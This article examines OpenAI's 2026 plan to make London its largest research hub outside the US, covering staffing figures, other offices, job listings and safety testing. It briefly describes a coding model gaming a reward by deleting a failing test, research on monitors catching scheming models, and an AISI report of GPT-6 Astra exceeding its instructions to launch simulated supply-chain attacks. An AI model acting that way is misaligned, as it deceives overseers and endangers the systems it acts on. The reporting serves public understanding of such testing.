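# OpenAI's London research hub

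## What OpenAI announced in February 2026

On 26 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced in a press release that it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. OpenAI has never published its own definition of a research hub, but here the term means an office where a company's researchers build or study its AI models, rather than one that mainly sells or supports products. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, spoke for OpenAI. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, welcomed the plan.

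OpenAI said it would invest more in its London operation, which then employed around 30 researchers, but it declined to say how many jobs it would create or how much it would spend, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI also set no deadline.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. As OpenAI explains in *Built to benefit everyone*, that business is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit), and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Both say their mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The February announcement did not move the company's headquarters from San Francisco or its European headquarters from Dublin.

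### The wording

OpenAI made several claims at once in February, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Reports differ on how London was to rank in size among OpenAI's research offices. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) says it would be the largest outside the United States, while UKTN's *OpenAI names London as its next major research hub* says the largest outside San Francisco. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* uses the first version in its headline and the second in its text. The San Francisco version is the stronger claim, because it also means London would be larger than any other American site outside that city. Kendall's statement and OpenAI's later remarks both say "outside the US", so the weaker version is the safer one to hold the company to.

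OpenAI's boldest promise was that researchers in London would "own key components of OpenAI's frontier model development". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, uses much the same idea and concentrates on large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) at the edge of current capability. To "own" work in this sense is to be responsible for it and decide how it gets done, rather than just help with it. How much responsibility London gets depends on what the "key components" are, and OpenAI did not list them.

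It did name four kinds of work that the Londoners would strengthen:

- data, the material from which a model learns
- evaluation, testing what a model can do, how reliably it does it and whether it behaves safely
- alignment, work to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend
- reliability, a word loose enough to cover both the consistency of a model's answers and the steadiness of the software underneath

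None of these is a stage in making a model. Chen described the stages in an early 2025 interview in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore miles ahead in depth of technical knowledge*. In pretraining, the model works through large datasets, picking up patterns and learning to predict. In post-training, developers refine the model to suit its users, for instance by presenting several responses to one prompt and training the model to recognise the most useful one. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model with rewards. Chen said its purpose was to develop reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first ChatGPT model built this way, which spends more time on hard questions before answering.

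Data and evaluation teams can serve any of those stages. OpenAI's wording would fit a London group that was responsible for a large part of pretraining. It would also fit a group that prepared data and ran tests for models that colleagues in California trained. The second group would still be doing serious research, but its role would be smaller than many readers would infer from the phrase "frontier model development".

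OpenAI's only claim about work already done was that its London team was contributing to Codex, its AI coding assistant, and to GPT-5.2, a large language model. The company did not say which parts of either came from London.

OpenAI said it chose London for its "unique concentration of world-class talent across machine learning and the sciences", a habit of working across disciplines, and the UK's universities and scientific institutions. In the interview a year earlier, Chen had already called London "another epicentre of talent for research", while saying that San Francisco remained the main centre for the more than 600 research scientists, engineers and software developers Chen oversaw.

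OpenAI spoke of "committing" to London and pledged further investment, but gave no sum, headcount or date. The hub's size ranking is therefore about the only part of the pledge that an outsider could hope to measure, and OpenAI controls the staff figures needed to do so. Chen also said that the research would help to ensure that OpenAI's technology "is safe, useful and benefits everyone". Claims about benefits to Britain in particular came mostly from the politicians.

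### DeepMind and London

OpenAI came late to London. DeepMind, a laboratory founded there in 2010 to build AI systems that learn for themselves, had already made the city a centre of AI research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around £400 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*. It now operates as Google DeepMind and makes the Gemini models.

DeepMind's founders have given two explanations for why London worked. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder and Nobel laureate, said at a London event in 2026 that the talent was already there and American companies were overlooking it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that Hassabis had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years, and was content to stay in London rather than move to California after the sale to Google. Mustafa Suleyman, another cofounder, said that being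 "somewhat removed" from Silicon Valley and its way of doing things had helped the start-up, and thought the best people would often work anywhere.

Founders may be biased when they explain their own success, but DeepMind's growth is real. It had a team of around 250 when Suleyman spoke, a few years after the sale, and by February 2026 it employed around 2,000 people in the UK. Having so many people who know how to build advanced AI makes London an obvious place for a rival to open an office. But OpenAI can't repeat Hassabis's early advantage, because it now faces competition there.

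DeepMind's own position in London has since become less settled. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and works from Google's base in Mountain View, California. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power away from London. A Google spokesperson disputed that, saying Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in the London office and the company was still committed to its presence there.

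### The office of 2023

OpenAI announced a London office, its first outside the United States, on 28 June 2023. OpenAI (2023) described the office as an extension of its "research and development footprint". Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of staff, said the company wanted to build teams there in research, engineering and "go-to-market".

OpenAI uses those three labels in almost everything it has published about London. Researchers devise training methods, run experiments and design tests to find ways to make models better or safer. Engineers build and run the software and computing systems that both the experiments and the finished products depend on. Go-to-market staff handle the commercial side. In July 2025 OpenAI said that its London go-to-market staff were helping British businesses, developers and start-ups to apply its tools, and that its research and engineering staff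 there were contributing to frontier models.

Research is easier to separate from sales than from engineering, because a large training run needs both researchers and engineers. Chen's figure of more than 600 combined the two groups. Anyone counting "researchers" in London has to decide whether to include engineers.

The 2023 office also had a political purpose. OpenAI said its London teams would work with local communities and policy makers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of driving innovation in "AGI development and policy" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). By 2026 the London staff included policy, customer support and sales employees.

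So OpenAI designed London as a research office from the start. In July 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions covering AI in public services, infrastructure and security research. The government's notice of the signing, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, reported plans for a larger London office. OpenAI confirmed that it meant to expand in Britain and said that details would follow in the summer. Chen's February 2026 announcement was therefore at least the third time in under three years that OpenAI had promised to build up its London presence. The new elements were the ranking and the promise that London staff would own parts of the model work.

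### The welcome

Kendall called the choice of London "a huge vote of confidence" in Britain's position at the cutting edge of AI research, and said it confirmed that Britain led the world as a home for AI work that is "both safe and transformative". MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026) based its headline on the second remark. Kendall also spoke about using AI to treat disease, support pupils and supply clean energy, and said the government was determined that people and places previously left behind would benefit "first and most".

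The first part of this claim has some support. OpenAI could have put its researchers in many cities, and it said it picked London for British talent. But one firm's choice of office is modest evidence of world leadership, and ministers welcomed the plan to enlarge the London office in nearly the same words they had used when OpenAI chose the city for its first foreign office in 2023. Chloe Smith, then the minister for science, innovation and technology, called that choice a "vote of confidence for Britain as an AI powerhouse", according to AFP's *UK govt hails OpenAI for choosing London base* (2023). The hopes for hospitals and classrooms are a separate matter, because they depend on who uses AI and how, and a British school can use a model trained in San Francisco.

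Mayor Khan called London "a global hub for AI innovation and investment" and said he was "delighted that OpenAI is anchoring its major new research hub here". Like OpenAI, he pointed to the city's talent and institutions. He also promised to make sure that the capital benefited from AI and that no Londoner was left behind. Khan was more careful than Kendall here, since he treated the benefit as something still to be secured.

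Kendall left government on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. In a parting statement, she argued that Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control" over AI (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Five months earlier, she had warmly welcomed the expansion of OpenAI, an American company. Burnham scrapped the technology department and gave Kanishka Narayan the AI brief with a seat at cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*).

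In February 2026, OpenAI planned to make London its largest research hub abroad. In April, after the company paused a large data centre project in Britain, a spokesperson said that London already "is home to our largest international research hub", according to Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Secures Major London HQ Following Stargate UK Pause*. Days later, OpenAI announced that it had secured a permanent office in King's Cross, but RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* still described making London its largest hub abroad as a plan.

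## What counts as a research hub, and as the largest outside the United States

An office is a research hub if people there build or study AI models. The word "hub" alone doesn't imply research. In May 2026 OpenAI said it would make Singapore one of its "global hubs" for engineers who set up its products with customers. Writers describing the London plan have also used broader terms. The law firm CMS, in *London calling* (2026), called it OpenAI's largest "research and engineering hub" outside the United States, which would include people who keep ChatGPT's servers running. Bowden (2026), in *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*, wrote of a "tech hub", which could cover almost everyone in the building.

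### How a research hub differs from OpenAI's other sites

A regional headquarters has a legal and managerial role. OpenAI's is in Dublin, and Stan (2026) explained in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its single establishment in the European Union in February 2024. This put the Irish regulator in charge of policing how OpenAI handles personal data. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million Italian fine against OpenAI because the Italian regulator had lost its authority to the Irish one. To hold this status, the Dublin office has to make real decisions about how personal data is processed, but it doesn't have to employ any researchers.

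OpenAI's Madrid office seems to be a sales office, which wins customers and looks after them. This inference is based on the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI opens Madrid office to speed up ChatGPT expansion* (2026) and on the office's vacancies. In August 2026, OpenAI's careers page listed three jobs based only in Madrid: an account director and a solutions engineer, both for large companies, and a "forward-deployed" engineer, who works inside customers' projects.

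An applied AI lab, OpenAI's name for an office that fits its existing models to customers' needs, is harder to tell apart from a research hub because its staff are also technical and may know the models very well. The difference is in what they try to produce. An engineer at an applied lab might build a working system for a bank by connecting a model to its records, without changing the model, while a researcher tries to improve the next model or learn something about the present one.

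Data centres are the easiest to distinguish from research hubs, since they are buildings full of computers that train and run models. A place can have a large data centre and no AI research. OpenAI paused its British data centre project, Stargate UK, in April 2026, but researchers in London can still run experiments on computers in another country.

OpenAI's London office does more than research. In April 2026 it had around 200 people working in research, engineering, customer support, enterprise, startups, policy, communications, marketing and sales, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office*. About 30 of them, or 15%, were researchers. OpenAI has not said how the other 170 divide between engineering and commercial work, so most of the office may sell and support products. "Research hub" therefore describes the group of researchers better than the whole office.

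### Three ways to be the largest

Suppose a company has three foreign offices:

| Office | All staff | Researchers | Work on the company's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | Runs a few tests |
| B | 200 | 30 | Prepares some of the data |
| C | 40 | 20 | Responsible for all the reinforcement learning |

Office A has the most staff, office B has the most researchers, and office C probably does the most work on the model, so a press officer could truthfully call any of the three "our largest".

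Total staff is the easiest of these figures to find, because companies announce jobs and file accounts, but it is the least relevant to a claim about research. The number of researchers is closest to the ordinary meaning of "largest research hub", though it depends on whether engineers are included. Chen's figure of more than 600 included them, while OpenAI's figure of about 30 for London covers only researchers.

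London's share of the work on models matters most for OpenAI's other promise, that Londoners would "own key components" of frontier model development. It is also the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed unit. One could count people, computing time, or the parts of a model on which a team has the final say, but OpenAI publishes none of these by city. London's 30 is about one in twenty of Chen's 600, but the two numbers are a year apart and count different kinds of staff.

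### London's numbers

The published figures for London look inconsistent until each has its date and its meaning:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 | All London staff |
| 2025, whole year | 110 | Average monthly employees of OpenAI UK Ltd, OpenAI's British subsidiary |
| February 2026 | About 30 | Researchers in London |
| April 2026 | About 200 | All London staff |
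| From 2027 | Up to 544 | Places in the King's Cross office |

The two figures for 2025 are consistent. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, took the average headcount of 110 from the subsidiary's accounts, which cover both its commercial work and its research and development. An average understates a growing company's headcount at the end of the year. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, 110 would be close to the headcount in the middle of 2025, which fits "over 100" in July. On the same assumption, the office grew quickly, gaining about 90 people between the summer of 2025 and April 2026, though most of that growth may have had nothing to do with research.

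Some reports in February mistook the 30 researchers for the whole office. The subheading of Bowden's article referred to an "existing London team of 30 people", although the body text correctly had 30 researchers. Laleye (2026), in *UK set for jobs boost*, wrote that OpenAI had "over 30 employees in its London team". Readers who compared this figure with the 200 London employees reported in April would wrongly conclude that the office had grown more than sixfold in under two months. Tech.eu and City AM both drew a comparison with Google DeepMind, which could mislead in a similar way because DeepMind's 2,000 people in Britain are its whole workforce there, not just its researchers.

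The 544 figure is the capacity of a building that OpenAI signed a lease for in April. OpenAI said it expected to keep growing in all its London functions, but did not say how many of the places would go to researchers. If researchers kept their 15% share, a full building would have about 80 of them. OpenAI could also reach the same total by filling the extra space mainly with sales and support staff.

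There seems to be no newer count of researchers. Tech.eu repeated the figure of about 30 in April, perhaps carrying it over from February, and OpenAI has not published an update since. Outsiders can therefore track the growth of the office but not of the research group.

### Zurich

OpenAI's Zurich office initially focused mainly on research rather than sales. It opened in December 2024 around Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three researchers hired from Google DeepMind. They specialised in multimodal AI, models that combine text, images and sound. The Decoder reported that OpenAI described Zurich as a new research unit that would start with multimodal AI.

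Heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*, published fourteen months before the announcement, described OpenAI's offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels as less focused on developing new technology than the Swiss one. That was a journalist's reading, and it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had been saying about London since 2023, when it promised a research team there. But it suggests that the London group had little reputation outside the company at the time.

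Zurich's standing did not last. In June 2025 all three founders of the office left for Meta, which was recruiting heavily for a new team. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the departures, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. The three were the only people OpenAI had named when it opened the office, so their leaving mattered more than three resignations would in a large laboratory.

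OpenAI still has a site in Zurich in some form, but it is unclear what remains there. *66 Open Roles in Zurich For You* (Bessi, 2026), a newsletter for people seeking machine-learning jobs in the city, said in August that OpenAI had "started hiring again" there. Its preview listed posts for a forward-deployed engineer, a technical lead for the same kind of work and a security engineer. OpenAI's careers page also listed a forward-deployed engineer's post in Zurich, but no research post. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was advertising for research engineers in Zurich for pretraining and post-training. The city therefore still attracts frontier research, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has rebuilt its group. OpenAI may still have researchers there, since a small team that isn't hiring wouldn't appear in job listings.

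### Singapore

OpenAI announced its Singapore lab in May 2026, as part of a partnership with the country's government. OpenAI (2026) called it the company's first applied AI lab outside the United States and said it would create more than 200 technical roles "over the next few years". Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information instead described a team of engineers and specialists that would expand *to* more than 200. The difference affects any count of OpenAI's Singapore staff, since the company already had a commercial office there.

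Those 200 technical people in Singapore have the job of working with local companies and public bodies in fields such as finance and healthcare. If they were researchers, Singapore would easily overtake London. The ministry's release describes them as helping partners turn frontier AI into "everyday economic capability". The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* likewise classed the lab as a unit for deployment and partnerships rather than research. It also argued that Singapore's home market was too small to justify 200 such people, so they would probably serve customers across the region.

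Forward-deployed engineers could give researchers valuable feedback. OpenAI places them at the point where "frontier research meets real-world deployment", and an engineer who watches a model fail in a hospital may well tell the people who train its successor. But customer support staff also learn where products fail, and counting everyone who passes on useful information as research staff would turn nearly every OpenAI office into a research hub.

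A few of the Singapore vacancies in August were closer to research in the ordinary sense. OpenAI was advertising exploratory hardware jobs there for its consumer products team, along with manufacturing jobs. Hardware work can be experimental, but it differs from work on AI models and doesn't make Singapore a candidate for OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States.

OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (about US$235 million) to the Singapore partnership, which also includes training and support for small businesses. It named no sum for London, even though London is supposedly its main research hub abroad.

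### Dublin

The choice of measure makes the most practical difference for Dublin. In July 2026 OpenAI had over 100 people there and said it would add 250 in two years, which The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) rounded to a future workforce of 350. In October it added another 200 roles and an applied AI lab. Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* gave the total as "at least 450" new jobs, when OpenAI had more than 120 employees in Ireland.

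Adding the 450 July jobs to Dublin's headcount that month, about 100, gives around 550 people. Using October's headcount of 120 instead gives 570, but probably counts some people twice, because a few of those jobs may already have been filled by then. Both totals are slightly above London's 544 places. The two new offices are also almost the same size, at about 88,000 square feet in Dublin and 88,500 in London.

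Dublin won't necessarily be bigger, because its figure is a hiring plan that OpenAI could miss, while London's is the capacity of a single building and OpenAI could rent more space. London was still ahead on the latest headcounts, with around 200 employees in April compared with about 120 in Dublin in October.

Dublin could pass London in total staff without contradicting OpenAI's claim about research. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles*, listed sales, engineering, user operations, human resources, finance, privacy and legal as the functions due to grow. The October jobs were for forward-deployed, solutions and privacy engineers, along with sales and user operations, and Stan described the new lab as a deployment unit. The introduction to The News International's article mentioned stronger "research" in Dublin, but neither list of jobs supports this, and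 the careers page had no research post for Dublin in August.

### Was London already the largest in February 2026?

London was very probably OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States. Another foreign office would have needed more than 30 researchers to surpass it. Zurich had lost the three people it was built around, Singapore's applied lab did not yet exist, and Dublin was a headquarters with no known research group. A rival site is unlikely to have grown that large unnoticed, though OpenAI has never published the figures by city that would prove London was the largest.

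The vacancies from the following summer suggest the same thing. Of the 750 jobs on OpenAI's careers page in August, 27 had titles beginning with "Researcher", "Research Scientist" or "Research Engineer". Of these, 26 were in San Francisco and one was in London, for a researcher to work on training models. OpenAI was also looking for someone in London to recruit AI researchers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which suggests that it had no larger research base elsewhere in the region.

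A careers page is a rough guide because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none, some research jobs have other titles, and vacancies are not reliable evidence about existing staff. Even so, the list is consistent with OpenAI doing nearly all its research in San Francisco and having one small but real research office in London. No other American city had a post with one of those three titles either, so the stronger wording that MLex and others used, "outside San Francisco", may also be true.

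The ranking is therefore a weak promise. London had so little competition among OpenAI's foreign offices that the company could have kept it in first place without hiring another researcher there, as long as it didn't build a bigger group elsewhere. London's rank abroad would be the same if OpenAI increased its staff there from 30 researchers to 80 or transferred important model work to the existing 30, though either would be a real expansion.

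## What London researchers do on OpenAI's models

Thirty researchers could still be important to OpenAI if they had the final say on some part of its models. OpenAI promised something close to this when it said its London researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development.

### Contributing, owning and deciding

If OpenAI wants to test whether a new model can repair faulty software, a researcher might contribute by writing fifty of the problems. The test's owner chooses what it covers, throws out bad problems and answers for the results. Senior executives, rather than either of these people, decide whether to release the model, and they may release one that did badly on the test or hold back one that did well.

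In February OpenAI promised its London team ownership. According to MLex, the press release described the team as already contributing but not yet having ownership. OpenAI did not offer the team any say over releases.

OpenAI's leadership makes that decision under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. As *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group may recommend a release or ask for more testing or stronger protections, but its advice goes to the leadership "for final decisions". A London employee could belong to the group, but as a senior member of staff, not as London's representative. These arrangements may change. Constantin (2026),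 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

OpenAI also uses the word "own" rather loosely. In *Applied AI Engineer, Codex Core Agent*, an advertisement for jobs in San Francisco, New York, Seattle and London, the team says "We own making the agent better", so the ownership is shared across four cities. London researchers might likewise own a model component as members of a group whose manager works in California. The February promise would then be true, but London would have less independence than a reader might expect.

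### From raw data to a finished model

Chen's outline of pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning covers the middle of model development. The four kinds of work that OpenAI named for London also include data, which matters most at the beginning, and evaluation, which matters most at the end.

Developers first collect text, computer code and other material, and then decide what to leave out. If the collection includes the answers to a public mathematics exam, a model trained on it could score well by recalling them, and its developers would think it better at mathematics than it is. Data researchers look for test material like this and remove it. Data work continues after pretraining because the later stages need examples of good answers, many of which people write or grade.

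Researchers then choose the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside it, usually by testing ideas on small models before paying for a large one. Next comes the large pretraining run, where reliability is a practical problem. OpenAI's advertisement for a London job, *Training, Process Management Engineer*, describes software that coordinates training runs across hundreds of thousands of machines or more. If each machine failed only once in ten years, a run on 100,000 of them would still have about 27 failures a day. Good software detects a failure, replaces the machine and resumes from a recent saved copy of the model, which can save the team from losing days of work.

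That job is the clearest London example of reliability work, although it is an engineering post and was no longer on the careers page by November. OpenAI may also have meant the reliability of a model's answers. A model that gives the correct drug dose nine times out of ten and a dangerous one the tenth time is unreliable, even if its average score is high.

In *Research Engineer, Codex*, an advertisement for a post-training job, the team behind OpenAI's coding models says it decides what an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) should be able to do and then builds "the training signal that teaches those abilities". For a coding model, that signal might be a reward whenever a program passes its tests.

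Such a reward can also teach the wrong thing, which is why alignment work is necessary. If a programmer asks the model to make a failing test pass, the model could fix the fault or delete the test. Either one earns the reward if it depends only on whether any tests still fail. Alignment researchers try to change the training so that the model fixes the fault or admits that it couldn't. OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a post in San Francisco, gives the aims as understanding what users are actually asking for, checking what the model did and reporting its limitations honestly.

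OpenAI evaluates its models throughout their development. Its job listing *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, also for San Francisco, describes tests meant to catch unsafe behaviour as it emerges in training, when there is more time to address it. The tests before release have a more formal role, set out in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with new Californian and European rules.

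To test for dangerous abilities, an evaluator might ask a model to solve the practical laboratory problems that stop a beginner from making a known biological weapon. A low score helps rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could help in a real laboratory. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from outside testers and from experts who try to make the model misbehave. It treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to bring out that ability. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high even with safeguards.

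### Making models more capable

OpenAI has also advertised a London post, *Researcher, Training*, on its Training team, which it says produces the large language models behind its research and products. The successful applicant will work on the flagship models, "enhancing intelligence, efficiency, and adding new capabilities". This job involves developing the models, whereas the four kinds of work in the announcement sound like quality control.

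The advertisement lists four areas of interest. One is architecture, where the researcher would design new arrangements, test them and scale up those that work.

Long context is the ability to handle a lot of text at once, such as a whole legal file. In the standard design, a model compares every piece of text with the others, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 10 billion for 100,000 pieces to about 40 billion for 200,000. "Efficient attention", which the advertisement lists alongside long context, covers ways to avoid much of that work without missing important text.

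Researchers in optimization study how training adjusts the numbers inside a model after each batch of data. A better method reaches the same quality with less computing. Researchers in the science of scaling study how performance changes as models, data and computing grow. They might train five small models of increasing size, fit a curve to their errors and use it to predict whether a model a hundred times larger would be worth the money.

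The other duties are to run and analyse experiments, debug the models and help with the software for training and running them. OpenAI wants people who have already contributed to major training runs. Safety is not among the duties, but a suitable candidate should be motivated by "safely deploying LLMs in the real world".

This job fits the phrase "frontier model development" better than anything on OpenAI's February list. At least some of the London research is meant to make the models more powerful. That doesn't contradict the announcement, which never said that London would work only on safety, but OpenAI emphasised checking and safeguarding models when it addressed a British audience, and ministers took up that theme.

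One advertisement can't show how the existing researchers divide their time. OpenAI's careers page, which listed 814 jobs in early November 2026, gives slightly more information. The table counts the jobs in five model-building and safety teams with titles beginning "Researcher" or "Research Engineer".

| Team | Posts | San Francisco only | Two cities | London only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
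| Post-training | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Systems | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

As in August, the only post of this kind reserved for London was on improving models in general. Alignment is one of the four specialities promised for London, but the Alignment team was hiring researchers only in San Francisco. Other teams also do alignment work, but this hiring pattern is weak evidence that London is a centre for it.

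London's strongest claim to lead an area of research is in data. Phoebe Thacker, who leads the London site, is also OpenAI's global head of data research programmes, according to Tech.eu. How much responsibility this gives her for data work beyond London is unclear, because someone who runs research programmes may coordinate scientists without directing their science. In November, OpenAI also advertised research posts on "data understanding" in San Francisco and in Zurich, where it had listed no research job in August.

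### Codex, GPT-5.2 and later models

ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reported Chen as saying that London staff were already playing a key role in developing products such as Codex and GPT-5.2. In the statement it quoted, Chen said more vaguely that the team was doing "leading work" "to support our latest breakthroughs". Chen runs the research organisation that the team belongs to, so this praise calls for caution. So does Thacker's description of London in April as "a key hub for our research".

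OpenAI's London staff could have worked on at least two parts of Codex. The AI model chooses what code to write or which command to try, and the software around it runs the command, returns the result to the model and keeps the process fast and affordable. The Codex research team, which trains the models, advertised jobs in San Francisco. The Core Agent team, which builds the central software, included London among its four locations. OpenAI was also hiring Codex engineers in London, under much the same job title, to work with customers.

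These vacancies suggest that London's work on Codex is mostly on the software around the model. There is less evidence of what the London group did for GPT-5.2. It could have prepared data, designed a test, improved the architecture or done a little of each.

In April, London teams were contributing to Codex and future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, but does not seem to have said publicly which parts of them came from London. It could do so without revealing secrets, for instance by listing contributors with their team and office. The public evidence so far shows that London teams help build OpenAI's models, but not that they have primary responsibility for any component.

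### Whether London's research makes the models safer

Chen said in February that research in London would help to ensure that OpenAI's AI is safe. For that to happen, safety work must take place there and affect what OpenAI releases. Unless outsiders can check that work, the public will have only OpenAI's word that it made the models safer.

OpenAI appears to want safety researchers in London. Its *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* offers a senior post in either San Francisco or London. The duties include research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, and on adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. A researcher hired in London would also put new methods into OpenAI's core model training, and so could directly change how a model behaves.

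OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* post, open in the same two cities, concerns AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. The work includes assessing risks before release, searching records of real use for the worst misbehaviour and testing whether monitoring systems can catch a model that is scheming. Researchers may also train models to misbehave so that they can study faults not yet present in OpenAI's products. This is the sort of alignment and evaluation work that OpenAI promised for London, although it could fill either post in California.

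The recursive self-improvement post is in the Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. In November, the self-improvement post was still open and OpenAI was still advertising for a Preparedness engineering manager in San Francisco. This supports OpenAI's statement that the team exists, but doesn't show whether the team kept all its former responsibilities.

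Some London jobs with "safety" or "integrity" in the title are about misuse by people. *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity* is for a London team that detects and stops harmful uses of OpenAI's products, from child abuse to cyberattacks, and prepares protections for new models. *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations* describes a new London team to deal with financial abuse and large-scale attacks on OpenAI's platforms. Such work can prevent serious harm, but these jobs don't show that London does alignment research, because blocking a criminal's account doesn't stop a model from deceiving an honest customer.

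Safety tests can change the terms of a release. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest risk level and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards. It is unknown whether any of the evaluation took place in London.

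### Outside checks

The AI Security Institute offers the most useful independent check on OpenAI's models in Britain. It worked with OpenAI before the company and the government signed their memorandum in July 2025. OpenAI (2025) said the two sides would explore sharing more technical information, improving the government's knowledge of what models can do, and doing security research together.

The institute has since tested OpenAI's models and published unflattering results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests run before Astra's public release. Other AI models simulated the computer systems, so nothing Astra did could harm anyone. The institute tested whether Astra would go beyond its instructions and launch supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies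 on. Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks so they could see what the model itself would attempt. The result therefore shows a worrying tendency in Astra, but not how often an attack would get past OpenAI's safeguards.

The cooperation continued with the next model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI called the network its hardest yet. Both models broke in, again with their cyber safeguards off.

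The institute's outside scrutiny has some effect, but it depends little on the research hub, because the institute can test a model whether OpenAI built it in London or in San Francisco. Having researchers in the same country may make it easier to discuss the results, though OpenAI's 2025 statement listed the partnership and the growth of its British office as separate plans. The tests also apply to the whole model, so they can't show whether a London team made it safer or more dangerous.

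OpenAI had its own reason to accept more scrutiny in 2026, because one of its model evaluations had led to a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI cited the breach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* as evidence of growing risks from more capable systems. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company.

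## Why OpenAI looks for researchers in London

OpenAI said it chose London mainly for its talent. Talent alone doesn't explain a hub, because a company can recruit people in London and move them to San Francisco. The case for a hub also depends on whether London has unusually many people able to do frontier research, whether OpenAI can hire them, whether many of them would refuse to move to California, and whether they can work well far from headquarters. OpenAI has publicly argued mainly that the talent exists, and has said much less about whether people would move or how well a distant team works.

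### The supply of talent

DeepMind's growth is the best evidence that London has an unusual number of such people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind made 49% of the hires for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. DeepMind's main base is London, so the city probably gained much of the region's experience in building advanced AI.

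Other companies have also chosen London. Since 2025 the city has attracted 86 AI-related investment projects from abroad, compared with 28 for Paris, which had the next most in Europe (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*). Anthropic said it wanted to be near Britain's "exceptional pool of AI talent" (CoStar, *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic*). Mike Wiseman of the property developer British Land said, "It's all about talent" (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London*).

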